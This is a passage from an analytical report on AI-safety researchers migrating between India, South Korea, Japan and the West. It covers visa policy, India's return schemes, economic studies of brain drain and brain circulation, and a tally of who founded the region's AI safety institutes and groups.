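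It isn't clear whether the green card queue makes Indians more likely to return. Some people presumably give up and go home, but others stay because they don't want to waste the years they have already waited. The queue can also discourage people from changing jobs, because a new employer usually has to file a fresh application, even though the worker keeps their place. An Indian engineer at Google who wants to join a small safety organisation may have to find one that can handle the paperwork.

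The limit also distorts comparisons between countries. The Korea Times reports that South Korea received 10.98 high-skilled employment visas per 100,000 inhabitants, against 0.94 for China and 0.86 for Japan. That is roughly 5,700 visas for Koreans, 13,000 for Chinese and 1,100 for Japanese. The limit is not adjusted for population, so large countries such as China and India will nearly always look low per head. The comparison with Japan is fairer, and it suggests that Koreans are much keener to settle in the United States or much better placed to do so.

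The Asia Business Daily's *AI Talent Now Key to National Competitiveness* lists three British alternatives: the Global Talent visa, the High Potential Individual visa for graduates of top-ranked universities worldwide, and the Scale-up visa for people joining fast-growing companies. The first two don't require a job offer, so a researcher can arrive before deciding where to work. This suits safety research, where many people start with a short fellowship rather than a permanent job.

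### Whether tighter US rules send people home

The effect of the H-1B fee on return migration is still unknown. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) cites a reported 92% fall in H-1B registrations by large IT outsourcing firms. These firms mostly bring software and support staff to the United States, so the fall doesn't show what happened to AI researchers. It also doesn't show how many people returned home, because registrations are for people seeking to work in the United States.

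Some people have returned because of visa problems. Bloomberg's *Trump's H-1B Chaos Is Fueling an AI Boom in Indian Tech Industry* (2026) describes Kunal Bahl, who had a job at Microsoft until the US government refused an H-1B application in 2007. He went back to India and co-founded the online marketplace Snapdeal. But journalists tend to choose people who became successful, and Bahl had a business degree rather than a research career. A researcher refused a visa today might move to London, Toronto or Singapore instead of returning to India.

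The 360info article suggests another reason to leave the US, which applies particularly to safety researchers. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its focus to national security. According to the article, early-career researchers who relied on government grants now face cancelled projects. That could push some Indians out of American universities, but it should matter much less to people at Anthropic or OpenAI, whose salaries don't depend on those grants.

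### India's return schemes

India's earlier schemes mostly paid for visits. In *Modi's latest brain regain scheme arrives at an auspicious moment*, Pushkar (2026) describes two of them. The Global Initiative of Academic Networks, launched in 2015, encouraged Indians abroad to work with Indian universities. The 2017 VAJRA programme brought overseas academics to India for one to three months a year. A third initiative, which encouraged selected universities to hire more staff from abroad, now seems inactive. NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, blamed the schemes' limited success on inflexible rules and slow procedures.

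A more ambitious scheme, the Indian Ministry of Education's *Prime Minister Research Chair (PMRC) Scheme* (2026), invites researchers of Indian origin who work abroad to spend up to five years at a leading Indian institution. Applications opened on 1 June 2026 and closed on 15 August. Fellows receive the annual payment shown in the table above, plus a one-time research grant of up to 50 million rupees (about $550,000) and help with moving costs.

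The number of places is uncertain. Pushkar gives a target of at least 120 people over five years. Careers360's *Education ministry plans Rs 14 crore grants for Prime Minister Research Chairs* found only 40 places in the scheme's concept note, while the ministry's cost estimates were based on 143. An official told the site that the ministry hadn't settled the number.

By the time the ministry reported to parliament, it had received 3,600 applications for fellowships and over 400 from host institutions, according to Careers360. That is 30 fellowship applications per place if there are 120 places, or 90 if there are 40. This is probably better evidence of interest in returning than any survey, since applying takes effort. We can't tell from these numbers how many applicants were good enough, or how many would accept an offer and stay after five years. The government doesn't appear to have announced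 who was selected.

Some of the winners would probably have returned anyway. In the study by Siraj and colleagues, about 27% of the Indian scientists who moved to rich countries later published from India again, mostly without a scheme like this one. If the fellowships go to people who already planned to return, they may improve those people's research but won't add many researchers.

Even if the scheme succeeded, it would do little for AI safety. AI is one of 13 priority sectors, so if the 120 places over five years were split evenly, it would get about nine, none of them reserved for safety research. Only highly ranked public institutions can host fellows, so a researcher who wanted to join an independent safety group or a private university would need other funding.

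Pushkar is nevertheless fairly optimistic about the scheme, mainly because Western countries have become less welcoming. The same article acknowledges that Indian public universities can be difficult places to work and that the pay is less attractive than what China or South Korea offered. Tamil Nadu's own scheme promises internationally competitive pay, research grants and a database to match scholars abroad with local universities. The state has also approved one billion rupees (about $11 million) for two new research centres. Neither the state nor the national government has announced any results so far.

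### South Korea and Japan

South Korea has recruited scientists from abroad since the 1960s, when it founded the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST). Some of KIST's recruits later moved into Korean companies and universities, according to 이 and 정's *해외과학자 유치요인에 관한 컨조인트 분석*, a study of how to attract foreign-based scientists. In the 1980s POSTECH offered exceptionally good terms to scientists overseas. In both cases the country created a new institution with jobs to fill. India's new scheme instead places individuals in existing universities, where they may have less control over how they work.

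A later programme, Brain Return 500, aimed to bring 500 outstanding researchers to South Korea by 2017, many of them to the new Institute for Basic Science (허, 강 and 송, *해외 과학기술인력의 국제적 이동 및 직장선택 기준 분석 연구*). Pushkar's article lists the programme among the successes that NITI Aayog wanted India to copy, but doesn't say how many researchers came.

South Korea has also introduced special visas for highly skilled foreigners, including the Top-Tier visa in 2025. These could reduce South Korea's net loss of AI researchers, which comes partly from attracting few people who trained elsewhere. They can't bring back most of the diaspora, because Korean citizens don't need a visa to go home.

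A report from South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute recommends learning from Britain and Japan, both of which gain more AI workers than they lose. It mentions Japan's J-Skip visa for highly skilled professionals, student exchanges with the European Union and efforts to bring Japanese scientists home. But Japan's net flow turned positive in 2020 and J-Skip began in 2023, so the visa can't have caused the change. Even South Korea had no net outflow that year, during the pandemic. Japan's policies may have helped since then, but the timing gives little reason to think they caused the turnaround.

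### What China's programme achieved

The best evidence on return schemes comes from China, which announced its Thousand Talents programme in 2008 and later added a version for younger scientists. In *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?*, Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) examined whom the later version attracted and how the recruits' work changed after they returned, and compared the recruits' publications with those of similar scientists who had stayed abroad.

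The programme attracted good scientists, but generally not the very best. Before returning, the recruits had been less productive as a group than the top young Chinese scientists abroad. This is roughly as expected, since the strongest candidates tend to have the best alternatives. A researcher Anthropic wants to keep will be harder to bring back to Bengaluru or Seoul than one whose contract is about to end.

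After returning to China, the recruits published more than their peers overseas. Most of the gain was in papers on which they were the last author, the position that usually goes to the head of a research group. Young scientists who might have spent years as postdocs abroad could run laboratories in China. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to larger teams and more funding.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the programme's effect. People who accepted an offer may have been more eager to lead a group than those who stayed abroad, and might have become more productive anyway. The results also come from the sciences in general, where equipment and staff can matter more than in some AI research. Still, they suggest that a country should spend at least as much on a returnee's research group as on their salary. India's offer of up to 50 million rupees for research is consistent with this.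 In AI safety, though, a returnee would also have to find students who want to work on the subject, and in a small field that may be harder than paying them.

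## What departures do to those who stay: economic studies

Losing good researchers can make a country's research worse, but poor research at home is also a reason to leave. Comparing countries that lose many researchers with countries that lose few can't separate these two effects. Economists get closer to an answer by studying cases where who leaves or returns depends on something unrelated to research, such as a government dismissing scientists for their ancestry or a personnel department assigning graduates to managers by a fixed rule. None of these studies is about AI safety, so their results may not hold in a tiny field where private labs do much of the work.

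### A model of what emigrants take and send back

*Brain drain or brain bank?* (Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues, 2011) treats emigrants as both a loss and a resource. Those who leave stop sharing ideas with colleagues at home, but they build up knowledge abroad that people at home may be able to draw on.

In the model, a researcher at home gets an idea from an unconnected foreigner with probability f. For a colleague in the same country the probability is (1 + c)f, and for an emigrant it is (1 + d)f. The premium c reflects the advantage of being in the same country. The premium d reflects both the emigrant's ties to home and any benefit from working somewhere better equipped. If a country has produced N researchers, D of them have emigrated and Z foreigners work in the field, each person still at home can expect this many ideas:

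Zf + (N − D − 1)(1 + c)f + D(1 + d)f

Multiplying by N − D, the number of people at home, gives the country's total.

Suppose a country has produced ten researchers, and 20 unconnected foreigners in the same field each supply one idea a year to each researcher. Based on estimates for India, a colleague at home supplies 1.8 ideas and an emigrant about 1.1. If nobody has left, each of the ten receives 20 + 9 × 1.8 = 36.2 ideas a year, and the total is 362. The table shows what happens after two people leave, depending on how much each passes on from abroad.

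| Ideas from each emigrant | Ideas per person at home | Total for the eight at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.6 | 261 |
| 1.1 | 34.8 | 278 |
| 3 | 38.6 | 309 |
| 7 | 46.6 | 373 |

If each emigrant supplies 1.1 ideas, the Indian estimate, everyone at home ends up slightly worse off. They would be better off if each emigrant supplied more than 1.8, the number that person supplied as a colleague before leaving. Restoring the country's total would take more than 6.3 ideas per emigrant, because two fewer people are there to receive ideas.

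In general, the first departures raise the total only if d > 1 + 2c + (Z − 1 − c)/N. Even in a large country where living near colleagues brings no advantage, d would have to be more than 1, so an emigrant would have to be worth at least two unconnected foreigners.

These thresholds assume that the emigrants would otherwise have done research at home. If the two would have taken ordinary software jobs instead, the eight others would have received 32.6 ideas each, as in the table's first row, so anything the emigrants send back is a gain. Whether emigration helps or hurts those who stay can therefore depend as much on whether the country had research posts for the emigrants as on how well they keep in touch.

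The model also implies that a country never benefits from having more than half its researchers abroad, however strong their ties to home. About four-fifths of Indian-trained NeurIPS authors worked abroad in 2022, compared with 23% of Korean-trained authors in 2025. By that standard, India has clearly lost too many, but only if it could have employed them as researchers.

### What Indian patents show

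To estimate the two premiums, Agrawal and colleagues studied 793 US patents that inventors living in India applied for between 1981 and 2000. They paired each earlier patent that these inventors cited with an uncited one from the same year and narrow area of technology. The pairing matters because inventors in Bangalore would often cite Silicon Valley patents even without personal ties there, since so much software comes from Silicon Valley.

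About 89% of the patents with an inventor in India were cited, compared with 56% of patents by Indians abroad and 49% of everyone else's. Relative to that 49% baseline, patents from India were 81% more likely to be cited and patents from the diaspora 14% more likely. If location made no difference, patents from India would be equally common among the cited and uncited patents.

Those percentages probably understate the difference. A baseline of 49% can only about double, which limits any premium to slightly over 100%. The ratio of cited to uncited patents is about eight times as high for colleagues in India as for unconnected foreigners, and about 1.3 times as high for emigrants.

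Identifying the diaspora by surname creates an error in the other direction, because it includes people who may have no professional ties to India, like the team member from Leicester in the earlier example. The 14% figure could therefore understate how useful recent emigrants are to their former colleagues.

The main finding is less clear in computing and communications, where being in India brought a premium of only about 12%. That estimate is based on 105 patents and is so imprecise that the true premium could be below zero or above 70%. If the premium is small, it could mean that computing knowledge travels easily, which would be encouraging for AI.

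For the most cited 5% of the Indian patents, the diaspora premium rose to about 100% and the home premium fell to about 35%. Agrawal and colleagues therefore hesitate to conclude that a diaspora never helps, since a few inventions account for most of the value. I am cautious about the size of this effect.

Every diaspora patent in that group was a real citation, but there were probably only about 15 of them, and with so few this can easily happen by chance.

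Company ties also mattered. When an inventor in India and an emigrant worked for the same company, about 87% of the emigrant's patents were real citations, almost the same as for patents from India. Without a shared employer, the diaspora premium was too small to distinguish from zero. By analogy, an engineer in an American lab's Bengaluru office might learn a lot from Indian colleagues in San Francisco, while a professor at an IIT might learn very little from them.

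The inventors who left also seem to have been unusually good. Patents by those who later emigrated received 18 citations on average, compared with just over two for the others. This comparison uses only 22 emigrants' patents, and it identifies emigrants by a later patent from abroad, so it omits those who left and never patented again. But it fits the pattern among India's top exam candidates, and it means that treating all researchers as equal understates the loss from emigration.

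### When the people who teach leave

Students appear to suffer more than established researchers when a department loses good people. The best evidence comes from the Nazi government's expulsion of Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from German universities. Some departments lost many professors and others lost few, for reasons largely unrelated to teaching quality.

In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the expulsion of professors in Nazi Germany to measure how professors affected doctoral students in mathematics. Raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between departments, made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor.

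Professors who kept their jobs fared differently. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) extended the work to physicists, chemists and mathematicians. According to an earlier version of the paper, the quality of a professor's local department did not affect their output, but the quality of their co-authors did. Unlike new students, who usually know only the people in their own department, established professors can work with people elsewhere.

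In a more recent study, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022), Gofman and Jin counted 211 AI professors who fully or partly left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 started companies. Gofman and Jin then compared how many graduates of each university founded AI companies.

A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders among students who graduated four to six years later, and with 20% less early funding for the companies those students founded. The 504 founders in the sample graduated over nine years, an average of 56 a year, so a 5% fall at every university would mean about three fewer founders a year.

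Departures in the last three years before graduation had no clear effect, probably because those students had already learned from the professor. Founders of other software companies weren't affected, which makes a general decline at the university a less likely explanation. Gofman and Jin also found no sign that the universities were attracting weaker doctoral students.

Inside Higher Ed reports on a CSET study that disputes the popular idea that industry has caused a shortage of AI professors. The study's finding is a reasonable objection to claims that companies have emptied the universities, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between universities that lost more professors and those that lost fewer.

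These results suggest that when an AI safety supervisor leaves India or South Korea, the harm will fall mostly on people who haven't started their training yet. If a professor in Daejeon leaves for London this year, the number of papers from Daejeon may hardly change at first. The missing researchers would be the students who would otherwise have finished in the early 2030s. The studies are less helpful for estimating the size of the effect, because founding a company and publishing in mathematics are quite different from testing an AI model.

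### When the chance to leave brings people in

Khanna and Morales (2024), in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, used changes in the number of US H-1B visas to test whether the chance to emigrate leads more Indians to train, as the later brain-drain models assume. Congress raised the annual limit several times around 2000 and lowered it in 2004, and Indian students' preferences are unlikely to have caused these changes.

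Khanna and Morales used records from 437 colleges to compare courses that had sent many graduates to the United States with courses that had sent fewer. Students on courses with more alumni there had more to gain from extra visas. The comparison allowed for differences between colleges and for changes in local demand for each subject. Doubling the visa limit would raise enrolment by about 9% to 13% more in a course whose American links were one standard deviation stronger.

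A 1% increase in migrants to the United States from a particular Indian region and occupation also raised the number of people doing that work in the region by 0.56%. Around 2000, India had two IT workers at home for every Indian-born IT worker in the United States. At that ratio, each additional migrant would correspond to roughly one additional IT worker at home, although the 0.56% estimate covers other occupations too.

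Khanna and Morales then built a model of both economies and simulated halving Indian migration on H-1B visas between 1995 and 2010. In the model, India's IT output in 2010 was 25% higher with the actual level of migration than with half that level. When Indians in the model couldn't change their subject or occupation in response, India lost from emigration. The 25% depends on many assumptions about wages and trade, so it is weaker evidence than the enrolment figures.

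India gained partly because many people who trained for American jobs never got a visa or had to go home when theirs expired, as the Richmond Fed and a Hoover Institution summary by Khanna explain. If everyone who studied computer science had been able to leave, India would have trained more programmers without keeping them.

The result probably applies better to machine learning in general than to safety. Someone in Hyderabad who learned to program but didn't get a visa could join an Indian software exporter, whereas someone who specialises in testing models for dangerous behaviour may find no equivalent employer nearby. The reward is also less certain, since safety teams at Western labs probably include only about 80 Indians. Safety researchers do learn general machine-learning skills, which makes the training less risky for students but also makes it easy for them to leave the field.

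Tighter US visa rules could create some jobs in India. *Understanding the Potential Impact of H-1B Visa Program Changes* (Morales, 2025) suggests that companies might respond to the $100,000 H-1B fee by moving work to India or Canada. *Talent flows and the geography of knowledge production* (Bahar, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) examined migration reforms in 15 countries over 26 years and found that innovation in other countries rose when the United States became less welcoming to migrants and fell when it became more welcoming.

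Bahar and colleagues also found that making it harder for inventors to move reduced patenting by multinational companies' local subsidiaries, while making it easier increased patenting by much less. This suggests that South Korea's new visas for skilled foreigners may bring only modest gains. The gains from US restrictions may go mainly to foreign companies' offices, which would help safety research in Bengaluru only if those companies chose to do it there.

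### What returnees do for their colleagues

Returnees can help people who never left, even without working with them directly. This effect is hard to measure because ambitious people may seek out returnees, and returnees may choose institutions that are already improving.

Choudhury (2016), in *Return migration and geography of innovation in MNEs*, avoided the first problem by studying 1,315 employees at a large American technology company's research centre in India, where rigid personnel rules assigned new graduates to managers. The most promising graduates therefore couldn't choose to work for a returnee. Those who reported to returnees filed disproportionately more US patents. An earlier version of the paper also found some evidence that returnees passed on knowledge from headquarters.

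The assignment rules make the graduates comparable, but not the managers. People who worked abroad and came back may have been better managers from the start. They may also have known how to get a US patent, which would raise the patent count without making the research better. Such practical knowledge can still be valuable to a young researcher in India. A returnee from a Western lab might know how to design a convincing safety test or whom to ask for access to a model.

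African medical research is a closer parallel to a field with few senior people. *Return on Returns* (Fry and Ganguli, 2023) studied a US government programme that trained African scientists in HIV research and encouraged them to go home. It compared 2,519 scientists at institutions that gained a returnee with similar scientists at African institutions that didn't. The two groups' publication rates had followed similar trends before the returnees arrived.

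Afterwards, the returnees' colleagues published about 5.3% more papers, and 8.6% more with international co-authors. This is only about 0.2 extra papers per colleague over five years, but each returnee had an average of 14 colleagues in related research, who together produced about 2.7 extra papers. Only about 1% of the colleagues wrote a paper with the returnee, which suggests that returnees mainly helped by introducing people to scientists abroad.

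Fry and Ganguli calculate that the programme cost about $9,200 per paper. That figure includes six papers by each returnee, though some returnees might have published as much without American training. If we count only the extra papers by colleagues, the cost is about $30,000 per paper, far below the $1.7 million they cite for an additional paper in the United States.

Fry found in *Bridging the Gap* that colleagues who lacked international contacts gained most from returnees. Fry and Ganguli report that Ganguli and Wang saw a similar pattern in China, where only lower-ranked institutions benefited. A returnee might therefore make more difference at a small Indian college than at KAIST, whose researchers already have many contacts abroad. AI safety could be an exception, because a KAIST professor with many foreign co-authors may not know anyone who works on it.

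The African study started with 244 returnees but could measure the effect of only 179, mainly because the others had no suitable colleagues. Its estimates therefore describe returnees who joined an existing research community. The effect of returning to a place with no one else in the field is harder to predict. A safety researcher who comes home to a department with no interest in safety may have no colleagues who would benefit.

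Some evidence also suggests that returnees matter less than they used to. *The Indian Returnee Paradox* argues that Indian start-up founders who stayed at home are now often better placed to build large companies, while returnees contribute in more specialised ways. Returnees may still have an advantage in AI safety, because it is a specialised field with few experienced people in India.

India and South Korea may also benefit in different ways. NBER's *The Rise of High-Skilled Migration from Asia to the US* describes relatively high return rates among Korean and Japanese migrants, and emphasises the extra training that migration encouraged in India. Data on people who earned US science and engineering doctorates between 2015 and 2019 show a similar pattern. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that among those who moved to East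 or South Asia within five years, 9% went to South Korea, 6% to Japan and 3% to India.

### Whether knowledge comes back from an AI lab

Published research seems to get more use near the person who wrote it, even though anyone can read it. Shvadron and colleagues looked at patents that cite the work of US-trained scientists who later emigrated. American organisations made about 70% of the citations to papers from before the move, but 50% of the citations to later papers. The destination country's share rose from about 2% to 10%. Some scientists may have changed subject when they moved, which could explain part of the shift.

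For an Indian who joins a lab in San Francisco, the comparison is less favourable, because labs keep much of their research private. In the worked example, two colleagues left and each supplied 1.1 ideas from abroad, so each person at home had a net loss of 1.4 ideas. If the two had joined a lab that let them share nothing, the loss would have been 3.6 ideas.

Secrecy is rarely that complete. Labs publish some of their safety research, partly because a test is more useful when other people can check it. An employee can also give career advice, recommend a student or explain a published method without revealing anything confidential. Someone who leaves the lab keeps most of what they learned, so secrecy should reduce the home country's benefits from researchers abroad more than its benefits from those who return.

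Agrawal and colleagues also mention the argument that emigrants can help their home country through better or cheaper imported products. If a Korean researcher in London makes a model less likely to help with a cyberattack, users in Seoul benefit too. This benefit may be large, but it doesn't give South Korea more people who can test models for themselves.

Patents are a poor measure of these effects. They can capture a new chip design, but a safety researcher's most useful result might be a free test or evidence that persuades a company to delay a release. Even for ordinary inventions, a survey cited by Agrawal and colleagues found that only about a quarter of patent citations reflected a fairly clear transfer of knowledge, and about half reflected none.

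Some studies measure outcomes other than patents. Waldinger measured students' careers, and Fry and Ganguli found that returnees' colleagues contributed to about 5% more policy documents, mostly from the World Health Organization or about HIV. These colleagues also won more US research grants, though such grants remained very rare. A similar study of AI safety could count how often AI safety institutes use a research group's tests, and how many of its students still work on safety five years later.

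### A field that can lose its last supervisor

All these studies estimate average effects, which can be misleading when a field has only a few dozen people. Suppose a country has two safety supervisors with four students each. If one supervisor leaves and the other takes on two of the four students, the field loses two students. If the second supervisor then leaves, the field loses the remaining six, three times as many. Studies of large university departments would not have predicted this difference.

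The remaining students could find supervisors abroad. Waldinger's results for established professors suggest that distant co-authors can matter more than colleagues in the same department, and video calls have made working at a distance much easier than it was in the 1930s. UNU's *From brain drain to brain bridges* argues that Colombians with foreign doctorates connect researchers at home with scientists elsewhere. But Waldinger's German evidence also shows that students depend heavily on their own department, so remote supervision probably works better for experienced researchers than for beginners.

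A small field can also recover quickly. One returnee who takes on four students would restore half the group in the example, as long as the students are interested and someone pays them.

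## Whether returnees founded the safety groups in India, South Korea and Japan

There is no sign that a returnee from a Western lab has founded a safety group in India, South Korea or Japan, although a single returnee could in principle do so. Of the eight groups in the tally below, governments ordered the creation of three, and foreign residents or an international organisation seem to have started two more. Only two of the founders are known to have studied abroad and come back, and both returned from universities.

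A group counts as a safety group if it lists AI safety or responsible AI as a main purpose and has a website, a profile or an official announcement. Companies and ordinary university departments don't count, though some appear in the text. For a government institute, the first director counts as the founder.

These rules favour groups with contacts abroad. A group with an English website is much easier to find than a seminar that meets in Korean at a provincial university. The tally therefore probably overstates foreign ties and undercounts founders who trained at home.

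A dash in the table marks a detail that the group doesn't seem to have published.

| Group | Started | Founder or first head | Who pays | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Responsible AI, IIT Madras | 2023 | Balaraman Ravindran | Google and other partners | 5 professors and 11 others in 2024 |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced 2025 | Indian government | Indian government | – |
| Axiom Futures, India | 2024 | Impact Academy | – | – |
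| AI Safety India | 2025 | Aditya Raj | – | – |
| AI Safety Institute, South Korea | 2024 | Korean government; Kim Myung-joo as director | Korean government | 6 technical evaluators |
| AI Safety Institute, Japan | 2024 | Japanese government | Japanese government | 31 staff |
| AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), Japan | By 2024 | Koichi Takahashi and Ryota Kanai | – | About 100 active volunteers |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 2023 | – | – | 29 listed members and guests |

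The second table sorts the founders by how they came to the work. ALIGN has two founders, so the eight groups give nine entries.

| Route | India | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at home | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Returned after a doctorate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Returned from a Western lab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign or international | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Still abroad but advising | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear, or nobody named | 2 | 0 | 1 |

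The row of zeros for Western labs is weaker evidence than it looks, because only five founders are identified by name and have some public career history. Even if those five were a random sample, finding no lab returnees among them would be consistent with a true share of returnees as high as 45%.

Very few returnees could have founded these groups, too. About 107 people from the three countries work on Western safety teams today, according to the earlier estimate. If 3% of them went home each year, that would be about three people, and most would presumably take a job rather than found a group. The field was even smaller in 2023 and 2024, when most of these groups began. The tally shows that the groups started without lab returnees, but with so few candidates, it doesn't show that returnees make poor founders.

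### A professor who came home in 2004

The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, in Chennai, is the clearest case of a returnee founding a group. Its head, Balaraman Ravindran, earned a first degree in Madurai, a master's in Bangalore and then a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, according to IIT Madras' *Professor Balaraman Ravindran*. He joined IIT Madras in February 2004.

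Ravindran's doctorate was in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. According to *Wizard of AI* (Sharma, 2018), his adviser was Andrew Barto, one of the field's founders. Ravindran had wanted to teach since childhood. He looked for jobs after the doctorate and found an opening at IIT Madras, where the basic pay was 12,000 rupees. Nothing in this account suggests that a return scheme played a part.

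CeRAI opened 19 years after Ravindran returned. In 2014, there was very little sign that his return had helped AI safety in India, because hardly anyone there worked on the subject. Evaluations of return schemes usually look at the first few years and would miss a case like this one.

Ravindran held a visiting position at Google Research, according to a profile by HCSS, a Dutch think tank. This was probably the visiting researcher post that IIT Madras dates to August 2020, in which case it came 16 years after Ravindran returned to India and lasted about a year. It may have helped with the centre's funding, but it doesn't make Ravindran a returnee from a Western lab.

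Google became CeRAI's first "platinum" consortium member and gave $1 million, according to IIT Madras (2023). The Swedish telecoms company Ericsson later joined as a research partner on responsible AI for mobile networks. The head of Google's research office in India also sits on CeRAI's board, so the centre has close ties to a company whose models an Indian safety group might want to test.

The centre's remit is broader than a safety team's and includes fairness, privacy and explaining how AI systems reach decisions. But safety was part of the plan from the start, according to a blog post by the centre's first employee, who had helped Ravindran write the proposal (gsk1692 (2023), in *Research Scientist @ Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) Launched at IIT Madras*).

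According to a CeRAI staff list, the centre's board in 2024 included professors at Carnegie Mellon, Ohio State and Arizona State. The scientific director of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, was an honorary adviser. This is a modest form of brain circulation, because board members can make introductions and comment on plans, but people in Chennai do the daily work. Of the 11 people on the list who weren't professors or associates, only five were clearly junior researchers. The others included managers, advisers and administrators.

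CeRAI also connects researchers elsewhere in India. Its *Associate-Fellows* lists 13 people, including Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, a computer science professor at IIIT Hyderabad. This links responsible-AI research at IIIT Hyderabad to the centre, though the tally has no separate entry for it.

If Ravindran had stayed in Massachusetts, CeRAI might not exist, but some Indian university would probably have opened a responsible-AI centre around 2023, when companies were keen to pay for them. Few people could have led it, though. Sharma cites an estimate of fewer than 400 AI researchers in India in 2018, and Ravindran joked at the time about being the country's only expert in reinforcement learning. He had also run another AI centre at IIT Madras since 2017, so the university didn't have to start from nothing.

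Ravindran's influence on policy would have been harder to replace. Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines, and represents India on the expert panel advising a British-led international report on the safety of advanced AI. In 2026 the United Nations appointed Ravindran to its 40-member scientific panel on AI. A professor in Amherst could have sat on the UN panel, but India would probably not have chosen one to draft its guidelines.

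Ravindran's career also shows how a returnee can add to emigration. He has supervised 247 students to completion, 12 of them for doctorates. Sharma reports that several work for Microsoft, Google, IBM and Amazon, though some of those jobs may be in India, and that another, Sarath Chander, went to Montreal to study further under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Still, Ravindran told Sharma that "it's really hard to keep people on in the universities", and said the companies' data draws them away more than the salaries do.

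### Institutes that governments ordered

South Korea's AI Safety Institute would have existed whoever led it, because the government announced it nearly six months before appointing a director. In May 2024 the science minister said it would open at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government laboratory, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*. The minister was speaking at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety. The ministry appointed a director on 12 November.

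Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, became the first director of Korea's AI Safety Institute (AISI), for a three-year term (The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*). Kim's bachelor's, master's and doctorate are all from Seoul National University (Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership*). The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, as a follow-up to the summit (The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*, 2024).

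Kim wrote or promoted an early Korean declaration of AI ethics, has led a university research centre on AI security and ethics since 2019, and helped with the country's AI Basic Act. So South Korea had people who could run a safety institute without bringing researchers back from abroad. But their background was mostly in computer security and ethics, which is different from experience testing a leading model inside the company that built it.

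The first employees also came from within the country. ETRI lent the institute eight people, and the plan was to reach 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30 (The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). By September 2026 the institute's evaluation office had seven people, one of whom dealt with law and standards (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). The other six ran models to test whether they would help with hacking, give out dangerous biological information or let users get round their safeguards.

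The institute did not publish the results of these tests for its first year and a half. In June 2026 it said it would begin to publish them gradually (ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026)). Until then, a researcher at KAIST could learn more about model testing from Western labs' published work than from the Korean institute. The tests now cover foreign and Korean models and examine how AI agents behave when they act on their own, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*.

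Japan's government also created its institute in 2024. It works largely through three existing national research bodies, for industrial science, communications and informatics. AISI Japan's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists at least ten projects. The informatics institute, for example, is building a dataset for testing language models and running a large experiment in which people judge the models' safety. Another project uses information from the web to check whether a model's statements are true. These bodies already had staff and laboratories, so Japan could begin the work without waiting for researchers to return from abroad.

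It is less clear whether India's institute exists yet. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, says in a call for partners that the institute "has been established". But *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reports that the official position in July 2026 was that the institute was still being set up. An opinion piece that October, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), argued that India urgently needed one. Most likely, the government has announced the institute and paid for research, but hasn't yet built a central organisation that can test models.

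The plan is "hub and spoke", with a central office coordinating projects at universities and companies. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser reports that IndiaAI selected eight responsible-AI projects in its first round. The government ordered the hub, but professors do the research at the spokes, and some of them will have doctorates from abroad, as Ravindran does, so returnees are more relevant than the government's role suggests. Counting returnees among project leaders could give a quite different result from counting them among founders.

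All three governments were following Britain's example, and South Korea got the idea through an international summit. Ministers can copy an institution without a Korean or Indian engineer returning from London to explain it, but it is harder to copy the skills of the people who work there.

### South Korea's universities and companies

South Korean universities already had relevant centres when the government institute opened. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* lists two of their directors among the guests at the opening: Oh Hye-yeon of KAIST's AI research institute, who has a doctorate from MIT, and Lee Eun-joo of Seoul National University's AI reliability centre, who has one from Stanford.

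Neither is in the tally, because someone who ran a centre in 2024 didn't necessarily found it, and the KAIST institute covers AI in general. Adding them would raise the number who returned after a doctorate from two to four, making returnees from doctoral study the largest category with a known route. The result therefore depends a good deal on whether university centres are included. In South Korea, returnees from doctoral study may be common among the professors who could supervise safety research, even though the government institute's director trained at home.

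Companies also do some of the testing. 정 visited Selectstar, which evaluates AI services that businesses already use and tries to make them misbehave to find their weaknesses. 김 describes ThinkforBL, which trains specialists in AI reliability and organises hackathons with an international network. Firms like these depend on Korean clients who want to know whether a product is safe to sell, and that demand would exist even if no Korean had worked at OpenAI.

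At least one Korean company supports research outside the country. Sahoo, a researcher who has also received grants from the safety organisation Apart Research, lists a $10,000 computing grant from AIM Intelligence in South Korea. The sum is small, but it came from an Asian company, whereas most of the funding in this section goes to Asia from American and British organisations.

### Japan's volunteers and foreign residents

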